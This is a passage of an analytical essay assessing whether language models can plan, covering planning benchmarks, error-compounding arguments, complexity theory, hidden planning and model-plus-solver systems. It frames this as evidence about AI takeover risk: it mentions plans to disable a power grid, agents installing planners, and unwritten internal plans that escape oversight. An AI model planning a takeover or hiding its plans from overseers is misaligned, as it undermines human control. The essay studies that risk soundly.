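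Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that would solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate, and the program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have remembered it. Still, the result fits Apple's finding that telling a model the method did not improve its performance. The models seem to have known the method but made mistakes while carrying out hundreds of moves in a row.

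A later experiment supports that explanation. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), researchers asked models for the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, with the disks numbered in a random order so that the models could not recite a familiar solution. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, as Apple had found, but the decline had the shape that small random errors would produce as they added up. Such errors can make a steady rise in difficulty look like a sudden breakdown. By Lawsen's arithmetic, a 10,000-token answer with no chance to correct mistakes is entirely right about 37% of the time if each token is right with probability 0.9999, but less than 0.005% of the time if that probability is 0.999.

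Random slips don't explain every failure, since they would not make a model fail after four moves in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so rarely appeared in the models' training data. For anyone who needs a working plan, a slip at move 200 is as bad as a failure of reasoning. But the difference matters for forecasts, because a fundamental barrier would remain as models improved. If the problem is an error rate, cutting it tenfold could take a model from almost never succeeding to succeeding about a third of the time.

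### Competition problems

The planning researchers Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested language models on much larger problems than PlanBench's. The first version of their study, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025), compared three models with the classical planner LAMA. The 2026 version, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, added newer models and stronger planners.

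The researchers took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. One was Blocksworld. The others involve making sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack), painting floor tiles (Floortile), running an elevator (Miconic), coordinating planetary rovers (Rovers), pushing boxes (Sokoban), collecting spanners to tighten nuts at a gate (Spanner) and delivering packages (Transport). The Blocksworld problems had between 5 and 477 blocks, compared with three to five in PlanBench's main set. The researchers generated 45 new problems in each domain, 360 in all, so that models were unlikely to have seen them. Each model got one attempt at each problem and no tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes, and two solved examples from other domains. A validation program then checked each plan.

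| System | Ordinary problems solved, of 360 | Obfuscated problems solved, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | Renaming makes no difference |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

The figures for LAMA, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from the 2025 version. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, solved none of the ordinary problems.

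Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems is small, and a different choice of domains could reverse it. GPT-5's near tie with LAMA, for example, depended on two domains. GPT-5 solved 20 more problems than LAMA in Childsnack and 30 more in Spanner, where it solved all 45 and LAMA only 15, but it solved 49 fewer in the other six domains combined. One possible reason is that a simple general method works in both Childsnack and Spanner, such as picking up every spanner on the way to the gate. A model that finds the method can apply it to problems of any size, while a search program may fail to find a plan among the many possible sequences of actions. LAMA was also limited to 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory on a single processor core, and it stopped at its first plan. More generous limits might have improved its score.

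Language models still trail LAMA in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. GPT-5 solved 14 Rovers problems to LAMA's 34, 35 Miconic problems to LAMA's 45, and 15 Sokoban problems to LAMA's 21. Rovers requires coordinating many separate jobs, as several vehicles gather samples, take pictures and send back data. Miconic is simple in principle, since an elevator can deliver everyone by taking each passenger in turn. But a problem can have up to 470 passengers, and LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 steps, so even a model that understands the task has to write out a very long plan without a mistake.

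However, models have become much better at long plans since the Apple study. The longest valid plan a language model produced in the 2026 version had 1,729 steps. If every step carried the same independent chance of error, a model would need to get each step right about 99.96% of the time to have even odds of completing such a plan. The length of the longest plan in a large test depends partly on luck, and some plans repeat a simple pattern, but GPT-4 could not reliably manage 16 steps.

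### What the disguised problems show now

The obfuscated problems matter most for Kambhampati's claim that models retrieve instead of planning. GPT-4 solved about 13% as many obfuscated problems as ordinary ones on PlanBench. With random names, o1-preview solved 38% as many. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, which used random strings throughout, GPT-5 solved 74% as many and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 94% as many. These figures are not strictly comparable, because GPT-4 faced misleading words and the last two models faced much larger problems, but differences between the tests are unlikely to explain a change this large. Wording still affects GPT-5's results, though it has little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

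In the first version of the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more problems in four domains when the names were obfuscated. In Blocksworld, for example, it solved 28 obfuscated problems and 21 ordinary ones. It attempted each problem only once, so some of this difference may be chance. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated problems, which suggests that it had to work out what it could otherwise have inferred from familiar names.

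A problem may still be familiar to a model after its names are replaced with random ones. The eight domains are public, and people have written about some of them for decades. Corrêa and colleagues found cases in which models recognised the puzzle behind the names. A model that recognises Blocksworld can use what it has learned about stacking blocks, so its score on obfuscated problems partly reflects its knowledge of old puzzles. But recognising a puzzle from its rules alone takes some reasoning, and GPT-4 made little use of a key that revealed which puzzle it was. Nor can a model recall the particular sequence of hundreds of steps that solves a newly generated problem. To test properly how much familiarity explains the scores, researchers would need domains with new logic as well as new names.

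Classical planners still need far fewer computing resources than language models. LAMA needs one processor core and very little memory, while DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. But planning with language models has become cheaper. The GPT-5 runs in the first version cost about $100, or roughly 14 cents a problem across both sets, whereas o1-preview cost 42 cents a problem on puzzles with no more than five blocks.

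Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual survey of the field, takes its planning figures from the first version of the study, in which the best language model only tied with LAMA. The model it lists as "Gemini" is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 155 problems, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The report also labels the test "PlanBench", although the problems are different from PlanBench's and far larger. Someone who relied on its charts would conclude that classical planners are still ahead in most domains and that disguising the names hurts most models badly, which was a fair summary of 2025.

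### Tests of newer models

Tests of some later models on other kinds of puzzle had less impressive results. *MindTopo*, a benchmark from September 2026, covers topology, the study of properties such as whether things are connected or enclosed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best average on the benchmark's planning tasks, 49.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had beaten every classical planner on the competition problems, scored 4.2%, and Qwen3.5 scored 0.2%. On the easy tasks, people solved 99.9% and GPT-6 Astra solved 81.9%.

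This is the best recent evidence for the sceptic. Humans find the easy tasks trivial, and a leading model fails nearly one in five of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's two results also show that we can infer little about a model's performance on one planning test from its score on another. But the *MindTopo* scores are rising quickly too. GPT-6 Astra's planning average is two and a half times that of GPT-5.6-Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that averaged 19.8%. And since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 19.2% on the benchmark's reasoning tasks, much of its trouble was probably in understanding the layout, before it began planning.

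Models also still struggle with impossible problems. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026) reported tests of four models on classical and new domains, using several methods. When the models had to write a whole plan in advance, they never recognised an unsolvable Blocksworld problem, though they detected 22 impossible cases in other domains, 13 of them in a single task. For three of the solvable tasks, no combination of model and method produced a correct plan in advance. One of these was in Blocksworld, where no task in the test needed more than 14 steps. The new domains were no harder overall than the classical ones, which counts somewhat against the idea that models succeed only on puzzles they have seen before.

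Some researchers still call language models brittle planners. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) does, but the work it cites for this is from 2024 and 2025.

### Shortest plans

Nearly all of these scores count any valid plan as a success. A language model cannot guarantee that its plan is the shortest, whereas a classical planner built to find optimal plans keeps searching until it has ruled out every shorter one. A checker can quickly confirm that a language model's plan works, but confirming that no shorter plan exists is harder. Corrêa and colleagues leave optimal planning as an open problem for language models.

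In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a Google DeepMind study, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models came very close to the shortest possible plans and clearly outperformed the planner LAMA on complicated problems with several goals. The models did the same on a graph puzzle with an equivalent structure but none of the usual vocabulary. LAMA is a weak comparison for plan length, because it is designed to find a plan quickly and not necessarily the shortest one. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the models may work through an algorithm in their reasoning tokens or represent the puzzle internally as a kind of map, and they report some evidence for each.

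The missing guarantee of a shortest plan hardly matters to the argument from weak planning. A plan can do harm without being the shortest possible, and people almost never have the shortest one. Failing to recognise impossible goals is a more relevant weakness, because a system with that flaw may commit to a plan that cannot succeed.

The first premise is still true of many weaker models, but it is false of the best current models if "planning tests" means the standard problems that sceptics based their case on. A sceptic can still say that language models fail some planning tests, including some that people find easy, but must then explain why those tests are better evidence about the danger than the ones models now pass.

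## Is there a reason language models could never plan?

The best language models now rival classical planners on standard problems, so anyone who claims that language models will never plan well has to identify something in their design that will hold them back. Sceptics usually argue either that errors accumulate as a model writes or that a model does too little computation per word to search for a plan. Both limits are real, but they apply mainly to models that answer without first working through the problem in writing.

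### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers. A model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on all the text so far, including its own mistakes. In the 2024 version of his argument, quoted in the post *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, each token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is always e, and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens stays within that set with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows.

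A model with a 1% error rate per step would get through 100 steps only 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. It would get through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete with a given chance of success s. If e is the error rate per step, the answer is ln(s) / ln(1 − e) steps.

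| Error rate per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Length with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.04% | 96% | 67% | about 1,730 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

With a 1% error rate, the 1,729-step plan that a language model produced in the competition tests would have had about one chance in 35 million of containing no mistakes. For an even chance, the model could make no more than about one mistake in 2,500 steps. But the formula does not itself limit how long a task can be. As the table shows, cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task about ten times longer, so LeCun needs a further reason to think that the error rate will stop falling.

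LeCun's formula uses the error rate per token, though, not per step. If each step of the long plan took about ten tokens, as a move in Tower of Hanoi does, the model wrote some 17,000 tokens. For an even chance of writing them all without a mistake, it could average no more than about one mistake in 25,000 tokens. But many wrong tokens do no harm. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working before its answer, and a mistake there spoils the plan only if it remains in the final version.

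LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption". Sinha and colleagues found that it fails, at first in a way that makes matters worse. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

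The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that answered without reasoning became more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own, and larger models had the same problem. Assuming a constant error rate is therefore too optimistic for such models.

Reasoning removed this effect and greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not carry out four steps without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan in these tests, so the results show that models can carry out long plans, but not whether they can find them.

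The formula also leaves out error correction. LeCun's version, as reported in *Highlights*, makes no allowance for it, and a more recent theory, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), explicitly assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption is reasonable for a finished list of moves, since an illegal move on line 40 stays illegal whatever follows, but it is wrong for the text a reasoning model writes before the list, where it can notice an illegal move and try another.

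Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that LeCun treats all tokens alike. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, and suggest that the rest become easier to get right as the text grows. If a 1,000-token text has 90 of these important tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens are never wrong, the whole text will be right about 40% of the time. But if the share stays at 9%, that chance still falls exponentially as the text grows, though more slowly. To avoid this, Arbuzov and colleagues have to assume that the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model together.

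A more careful version of LeCun's worry is that developers train a model to continue text that people wrote, but the model then has to continue its own text, which is less reliable. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that the resulting errors need not, in principle, grow with the length of the text, even when the model cannot match its training data exactly. It also proves that efficient training methods can remove only part of this growth. These results apply to learning by imitation, but developers now also reward models for the outcomes of their own attempts, which gives the models practice at recovering from mistakes.

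### Fixed computation per token

Kambhampati's argument starts from how long planning takes. A harder problem usually has more possible sequences of actions, so a program that searches through them needs longer. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that produce each token by passing the text through the same fixed stack of layers, whether the question is easy, hard or unanswerable. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 2024 conclusion by Kambhampati and colleagues that a system that spends constant time on each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own".

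If a model does not search for its plans, Kambhampati thinks it must produce the correct ones by approximate retrieval. In his CACM column, he argues that training a model further on solved planning problems might raise its score, but would only give it more plans to retrieve. He also does not expect a model to improve by criticizing its own plans. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but that helps only a system that actually checks, and he sees no reason to think that a model retrieving guesses would judge them better than it produces them.

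GPT-4's score collapsed when the names in the problems changed, as the retrieval argument predicted, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's score hardly changes. Even if Gemini retrieves a very general method and applies it to each new problem, a system that does this reliably is planning in the sense that planning researchers use. The retrieval argument remains a claim about what models cannot do only if it predicts which problems they will fail.

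A fixed amount of computation per token does not imply that a model is only retrieving answers, because it can do more computation on a problem by writing more tokens. In *Highlights*, LeCun argues from fixed computation to retrieval as Kambhampati does, and also says that the total computation is proportional to the number of tokens in the answer. A computer's processor also does a limited amount of work in each cycle, and it solves harder problems by running for more cycles.

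This also helps explain GPT-4's poor results. When GPT-4 wrote a Blocksworld plan without reasoning first, every token was part of the plan, so it had no room to try a move, see that it didn't work, and take it back. A reasoning model can try and discard moves before it writes the plan.

### What written steps make possible

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) uses complexity theory to show that the benefit of the extra space depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the problem.

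A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a size that grows polynomially with the problem's length. Assuming some standard conjectures, TC⁰ excludes a very simple form of planning, deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. If the points are states and the links are actions, a route is a plan. So Kambhampati and LeCun are probably right about a model that answers immediately.

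Written steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can imitate any finite-state machine, such as the controller of a vending machine. If it grows with the square of the length, the model can solve the route problem. If it can grow as any polynomial, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

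*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how the transformer in the proof imitates a Turing machine, an idealized computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer has no tape, so it writes a record of what the machine does at each step. To find the symbol under the machine's head, it adds up the head's past movements to get the current position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads off what the machine wrote. With no limit on the number of written steps, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine.

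These theorems refute the claim that no transformer could search for a plan, but they do not show that training will produce one that does. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that suitable connection strengths exist in a slightly idealized transformer, and they note that a polynomial number of steps may require too much computation to be practical. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider the link between such theorems and real trained models a central open challenge.

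He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, provide some evidence about trained models. One task is to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement, where a guess is right one time in 60. They trained small transformers to write down the running result after each rearrangement. These models solved series of every length tested, from 8 to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the written steps before the answer. Models that learned to answer without written steps also fell to chance once the series became too long for the number of layers they had.

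The team then erased the reasoning of larger open models on two sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy dropped by between 52 and 82 percentage points. This result is harder to interpret because the reasoning often states the answer before it ends, so erasing the reasoning often erases the answer too. The rearrangement task is better evidence that models depend on the written steps to solve problems.

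Even a polynomial number of steps is not enough for planning in general. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Planning is hard partly because a short description can define an enormous network of states. For example, 100 facts, each true or false, allow 2¹⁰⁰ states. The shortest plan may also be exponentially long, as it is in Tower of Hanoi.

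Theorists expect that no method can solve all such problems in polynomial time. But this applies to LAMA and to people as much as to language models, and people plan well enough to run armies. Most problems that anyone needs to solve are much easier than the worst case. If theorists are right, the theorem does mean that no AI system, however intelligent, could quickly find a plan for every achievable goal.

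Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, discuss a related argument by van Rooij and colleagues, who claim to prove that nobody can feasibly recreate human-like cognition by computational means. Even if that proof is sound, a dangerous planner would not need to think like a human, since the classical planner LAMA can plan without doing so.

### Planning inside the model

A model might also plan without writing anything down. GPT-4 had trouble with a poem whose last line had to reverse its first, and Newport thought this showed that language models cannot look ahead. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it wrote rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it began the second line, its internal activity represented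 "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings.

The researchers then changed that activity. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it often wrote a line that ended in "green". So the planned word affected both the ending and the words leading up to it. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

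Later studies disagree about how common this is. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in a network. They could change the rhyme at the end of the second line by altering a model's activity at the end of the first. They also took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word, and asked each model to fill the gap without seeing the first line. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words led up to that rhyme. Maar and colleagues conclude that such planning is universal among language models.

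In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter test, counting an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model both to write a particular word later and to prepare for that word. They found clear cases over very short distances. Asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 represents "accountant" and therefore writes "an" instead of "a". The smallest versions always write "a". In rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could often make the larger models end on a new rhyme, but the models didn't prepare for it, as the words before it fitted the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

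*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that a model can contain information about a coming rhyme without using it. In the largest models of three families, Ma and Rui could read the rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, while the other models hardly ever did. Those models seem to get the rhyme from the first line's last word as they write, so they don't need a plan made at the line break. One of them, Llama-3.1-70B, is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B, so size alone does not explain the difference.

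These experiments show that a system trained to predict the next token can look beyond it, but they don't show much more. The plans cover a line of verse or less, and when Ma and Rui used the models' activity to predict words eight tokens ahead in ordinary prose, their predictions were no better than ones based on general word frequencies. The open models tested are also all much weaker than today's best.

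Hanna and Ameisen suggest why training might produce so little hidden planning. Ordinary training does not penalize a model for failing to prepare for an upcoming word, because the training text supplies the right preparation anyway. Training a model on the results of its own writing does penalize this failure, so the training that produces reasoning models may encourage more hidden planning. That would matter for safety as well as ability, because people cannot read a plan that a model never writes down.

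### Does simulated reasoning count?

Kempt and Lavie argue that reasoning models simulate a person who thinks out loud, tests the results and tries again, and that this simulation is a genuine form of reasoning, though a brittle one. They are answering critics who accept that these models produce good answers but deny that they reason. These critics include Felin and Holweg, who wrote in 2024 that models only compute outputs from inputs, whereas people reason from beliefs about what causes what. A person can reject a plan because it is impossible, even if it resembles many plans that worked.

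This objection bears on planning because a planner has to predict what its actions will do. LeCun similarly argues that text is too poor a source for learning how the world responds to actions. He estimates in *Highlights* that a language model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, while a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. *Highlights* notes that another estimate of the eye's capacity would make the child's figure ten times smaller.

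He also thinks nobody knows how to train a system to plan at several levels at once. A traveller, for example, might decide to fly to Paris, then to take a taxi to the airport, then to stand up from the chair. He may be right about the lowest level, since controlling muscles or robot limbs is hard to learn from text. But the higher levels are easy to put into words, and much valuable work, including programming, doesn't involve the lower ones. His point about data also becomes weaker as models learn from images and the results of their own actions.

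The risk of a takeover depends little on whether we call the process reasoning. A working plan to disable an electrical grid is just as dangerous if it comes from a simulation of thought. The critics' view matters only if it correctly predicts that models will fail in unfamiliar situations. LeCun expects them to, because training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible requests, and he compares a language model to "a giant lookup table". That would be reassuring if it were accurate, because no AI system has ever taken over the world, so there is no successful plan to look up. But models now solve newly generated problems in which the names are meaningless, which no lookup table of past answers could do. A sceptic can still doubt that this ability extends from puzzles with fixed rules to a world where people would resist.

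## Does it matter if a tool does the planning?

Showing that a language model cannot plan reveals a limit of only one component of the system that would carry out a takeover. That system might also include the programs the model can run and the records it keeps. Few people can multiply six-digit numbers in their heads, but they can do it with a calculator. Planning programs are about as easy to get as calculators, and an agent with full control of a computer could install the free planner Fast Downward.

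Whether this reply succeeds depends on how well language models work with other programs. Researchers have mostly tried having the model translate a problem for a classical planner, propose plans for other programs to check, or write part of the search program.

### Translating the problem for a planner

Classical planners cannot read English, but language models can translate it. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits the work into three steps. The model reads a description of the problem and writes a PDDL file with the objects, starting state and goal. A classical planner then searches for a plan, and the model puts the plan back into English. A human expert writes the rules in advance, in a separate domain file. The model also sees one example of a problem and its translation.

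In one of their problems, five blocks stand in a single tower. From top to bottom they are b5, b3, b4, b2 and b1. The goal is to have b4 on b1, b1 on b2, and b3 on b5. When GPT-4 tried to plan by itself, it got one move wrong:

| Move | GPT-4 alone | Classical planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b5 to the table | b5 to the table |
| 2 | b3 onto b5 | b3 onto b5 |
| 3 | b4 to the table | b4 to the table |
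| 4 | b2 onto b5 (illegal, because b3 is on b5) | b2 to the table |
| 5 | b1 onto b2 | b1 onto b2 |
| 6 | b4 onto b1 | b4 onto b1 |

To get the planner's solution, GPT-4 only had to describe the problem. A correct file looks like this:

```
(:objects b1 b2 b3 b4 b5)
(:init (arm-empty) (clear b5) (on b5 b3) (on b3 b4)
       (on b4 b2) (on b2 b1) (on-table b1))
(:goal (and (on b4 b1) (on b1 b2) (on b3 b5)))
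```

Without an example to follow, GPT-4 wrote `(empty)` where the domain file uses `(arm-empty)`, and it left out `(on-table b1)`. Either mistake alone would prevent the planner from finding a plan. For instance, if the file doesn't place b1 on the table, no legal action can pick it up. Once GPT-4 had seen an example, it wrote a file that the planner could use. The planner returned 12 actions, two for each move in the table.

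Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 problems in each of seven domains. It solved 90% of the Blocksworld problems with the planner, compared with 30% alone. The planner raised its success rate from 0% to 100% on problems in which a robot bartender mixes cocktails, and from 15% to 90% on problems about changing flat tyres. GPT-4 solved no Floortile problems with or without the planner. Most of the failures with the planner came from faulty files, such as ones that did not connect the floor tiles to each other. Without the example translation, GPT-4 and the planner together solved no problems in any domain.

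Translation has a larger advantage on big problems, because the description of a problem grows much more slowly than the number of possible arrangements. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, tested three models on Blocksworld problems with up to 100 blocks. By 30 blocks, none of the models could solve more than 20% of the problems alone. When Gemini 3 Flash instead translated the problems into files for a planner, it scored 100% at every size up to 100 blocks. The planner often ran out of time on the largest problems, so this score is the share of files that exactly matched a correct one, not the share of problems solved.

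These descriptions listed every block, whereas people usually describe large problems briefly. A one-sentence description of 10,000 blocks, with all the even-numbered ones in one stack, becomes tens of thousands of lines of PDDL. Jiang and colleagues found that translation was often less accurate on such problems, with accuracy sometimes falling by more than half even for the best models. Those models overcame this by writing a short Python program that generated the file.

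In both of these studies the model received the rules, but in *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) it had to work them out. The agent receives a plain description and the names of the actions, but not their preconditions or effects. It writes both PDDL files, runs a planner, reads the error messages and revises the files as often as it chooses, up to a limit. A second call to the model checks the resulting plan for steps that make no sense. In a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, for example, the files often allowed a ring to be taken from underneath another one. The success rate on that puzzle was 93% with this review and 40% without it.

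With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent solved 95 of 106 problems (89.6%), while the same model planning directly solved 79 (74.5%). In nine of its failures, the agent produced a plan that did not work. People no longer have to write the rules for problems like these, which removes one of the main limits of the 2023 design.

### When a solver makes things worse

A planner helps only if the model is better at describing the problem than at solving it. Suppose the model describes a problem correctly with probability t, and the planner solves a correctly described problem with probability s. Together they will succeed about t × s of the time, since a wrong description rarely leads to a right plan. Even a perfect planner won't help a model whose unaided success rate is higher than t. Laule and colleagues also tested two older translation methods with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and these solved 45.3% and 34.9%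 of the problems, far fewer than the model solved alone.

The clearest case comes from Mystery Blocksworld, the version of the puzzle with misleading names. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) asked models to translate 100 of these problems into answer set programming, a logic language suited to rules with exceptions. A solver ran each program, and the model accepted the result or rewrote the program. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

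| Model | Alone | With solver, no revisions | With solver and revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7 | 86.0 | 98.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.3 | 70.0 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.7 | 50.0 | 81.7 |
| o4-mini | 81.0 | 13.0 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10.3 | 1.0 | 13.7 |

The solver raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by almost 15 points and lowered o4-mini's by about 8. o4-mini's scores varied by only two or three points between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain its drop. Its first programs were nearly always wrong, and an average of three revisions per problem did not fully correct them. Ishay and Lee suggest that o4-mini is relatively good at direct reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Flash is relatively good at writing code.

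A model's familiarity with the solver's language also matters. All the solver scores in the table come from models that had a short guide to answer set programming. Without the guide, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69%, worse than it did with no solver at all. It scored 98% without a guide when it used a different kind of solver, whose language is much more common in public code. The solver helped o4-mini on most other tests. The model's score fell by three points on questions with contradictory information, but its average across all the study's benchmarks, which included logic puzzles and Sudoku variants, rose from 63.4% to 82.3%.

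Some translation errors are hard to notice. A file with a syntax error fails at once, but a file with correct syntax that describes the wrong problem can give the user a valid plan for that wrong problem. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), more than 96% of models' PDDL translations on a benchmark called Planetarium had correct syntax, but at most 34.2% had the correct meaning. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) found something similar for tasks with durations and steps that can overlap, such as cooking a meal. The PDDL files contained 99% of the right actions but only about 10% of the dependencies between them and 1% of the goals. A planner could still produce a plan from such a file, but the plan might leave out necessary steps. The models made few errors when they wrote for a scheduling solver instead, which needed less information.

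Simpler translations are already fairly reliable. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate informal goals written by video-game testers. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%. But the models translated only the goal, and even a 4% error rate is high if nobody checks the result.

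### Proposing plans for other programs to check

Kambhampati's group thinks translation is too small a role for language models. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, propose that the model guess plans while other programs reject the bad ones. The process works as follows:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
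2. A set of critics examines the plan. Hard critics test whether it works, for example by checking each step against the PDDL rules. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and may themselves be language models.
3. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, which may contain anything from "try again" to a list of every mistake.
4. The model writes another plan, and the cycle repeats until every hard critic accepts one or the system reaches its limit.

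In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) claim that a language model paired with checkers is guaranteed to output only correct plans, provided that the checkers make no mistakes and cover every requirement. The system may still fail to find a plan. In tests with up to 15 rounds of planning and checking, it solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of Logistics problems, but only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems.

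A checker can reject bad plans, but the loop still depends on the model to produce a good one. GPT-4 alone solved 34% of ordinary Blocksworld problems. If each of 15 attempts had an independent 34% chance of success, the loop would have solved more than 99% of them. When the problems used misleading names, GPT-4 alone solved about 4%, and 15 independent attempts would have solved nearly half. The actual results were much lower in both cases, so the model must have kept failing on the same problems.

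Travel planning gave a similar result. With the best earlier methods, GPT-3.5 Turbo met all of a traveller's requirements in only 0.7% of cases. Adding critics to check things like the budget raised its success rate about sixfold, which would still be only about 4%.

Kambhampati insists on automatic checkers partly because people can give the answer away. In his CACM column, he compares prompting by a person to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from its questioner. Someone who knows the right answer and keeps asking the model to try again until it finds it deserves the credit for the plan. A classical planner likewise deserves the credit for a plan that came mostly from it, but this matters little for risk, because the plan works just as well whether it came mostly from the tool or the model.

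A model checks solutions less reliably than a separate program does. Kambhampati and colleagues report that when GPT-4 checked its own solutions to problems similar to map colouring, its results got worse because it rejected correct solutions and moved on to wrong ones. Later models are better at this but still make mistakes. In Ishay and Lee's experiments, 5% of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3.

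Running a model in a loop without a planner or an outside checker may not help. The best system in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a whole plan in advance. When agents acted one step at a time, the best solved only 40%, even though they could have made a full plan first and followed it. They seldom looked at the current state before acting, and a single illegal action ended the attempt. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is far behind today's best, so the exact scores are probably out of date. But anyone who argues that the whole system can plan has to specify which tools it has.

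### Writing part of the search program

A classical planner usually decides where to search next using a heuristic, a formula that estimates how far a state is from the goal. Good heuristics have taken researchers years to develop. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had language models write them instead. They gave a model the rules of a domain, two sample problems and some heuristics for other domains, and asked it 25 times for a heuristic written in Python. They tried all 25 on training problems, kept the best, and used it for every new problem in that domain.

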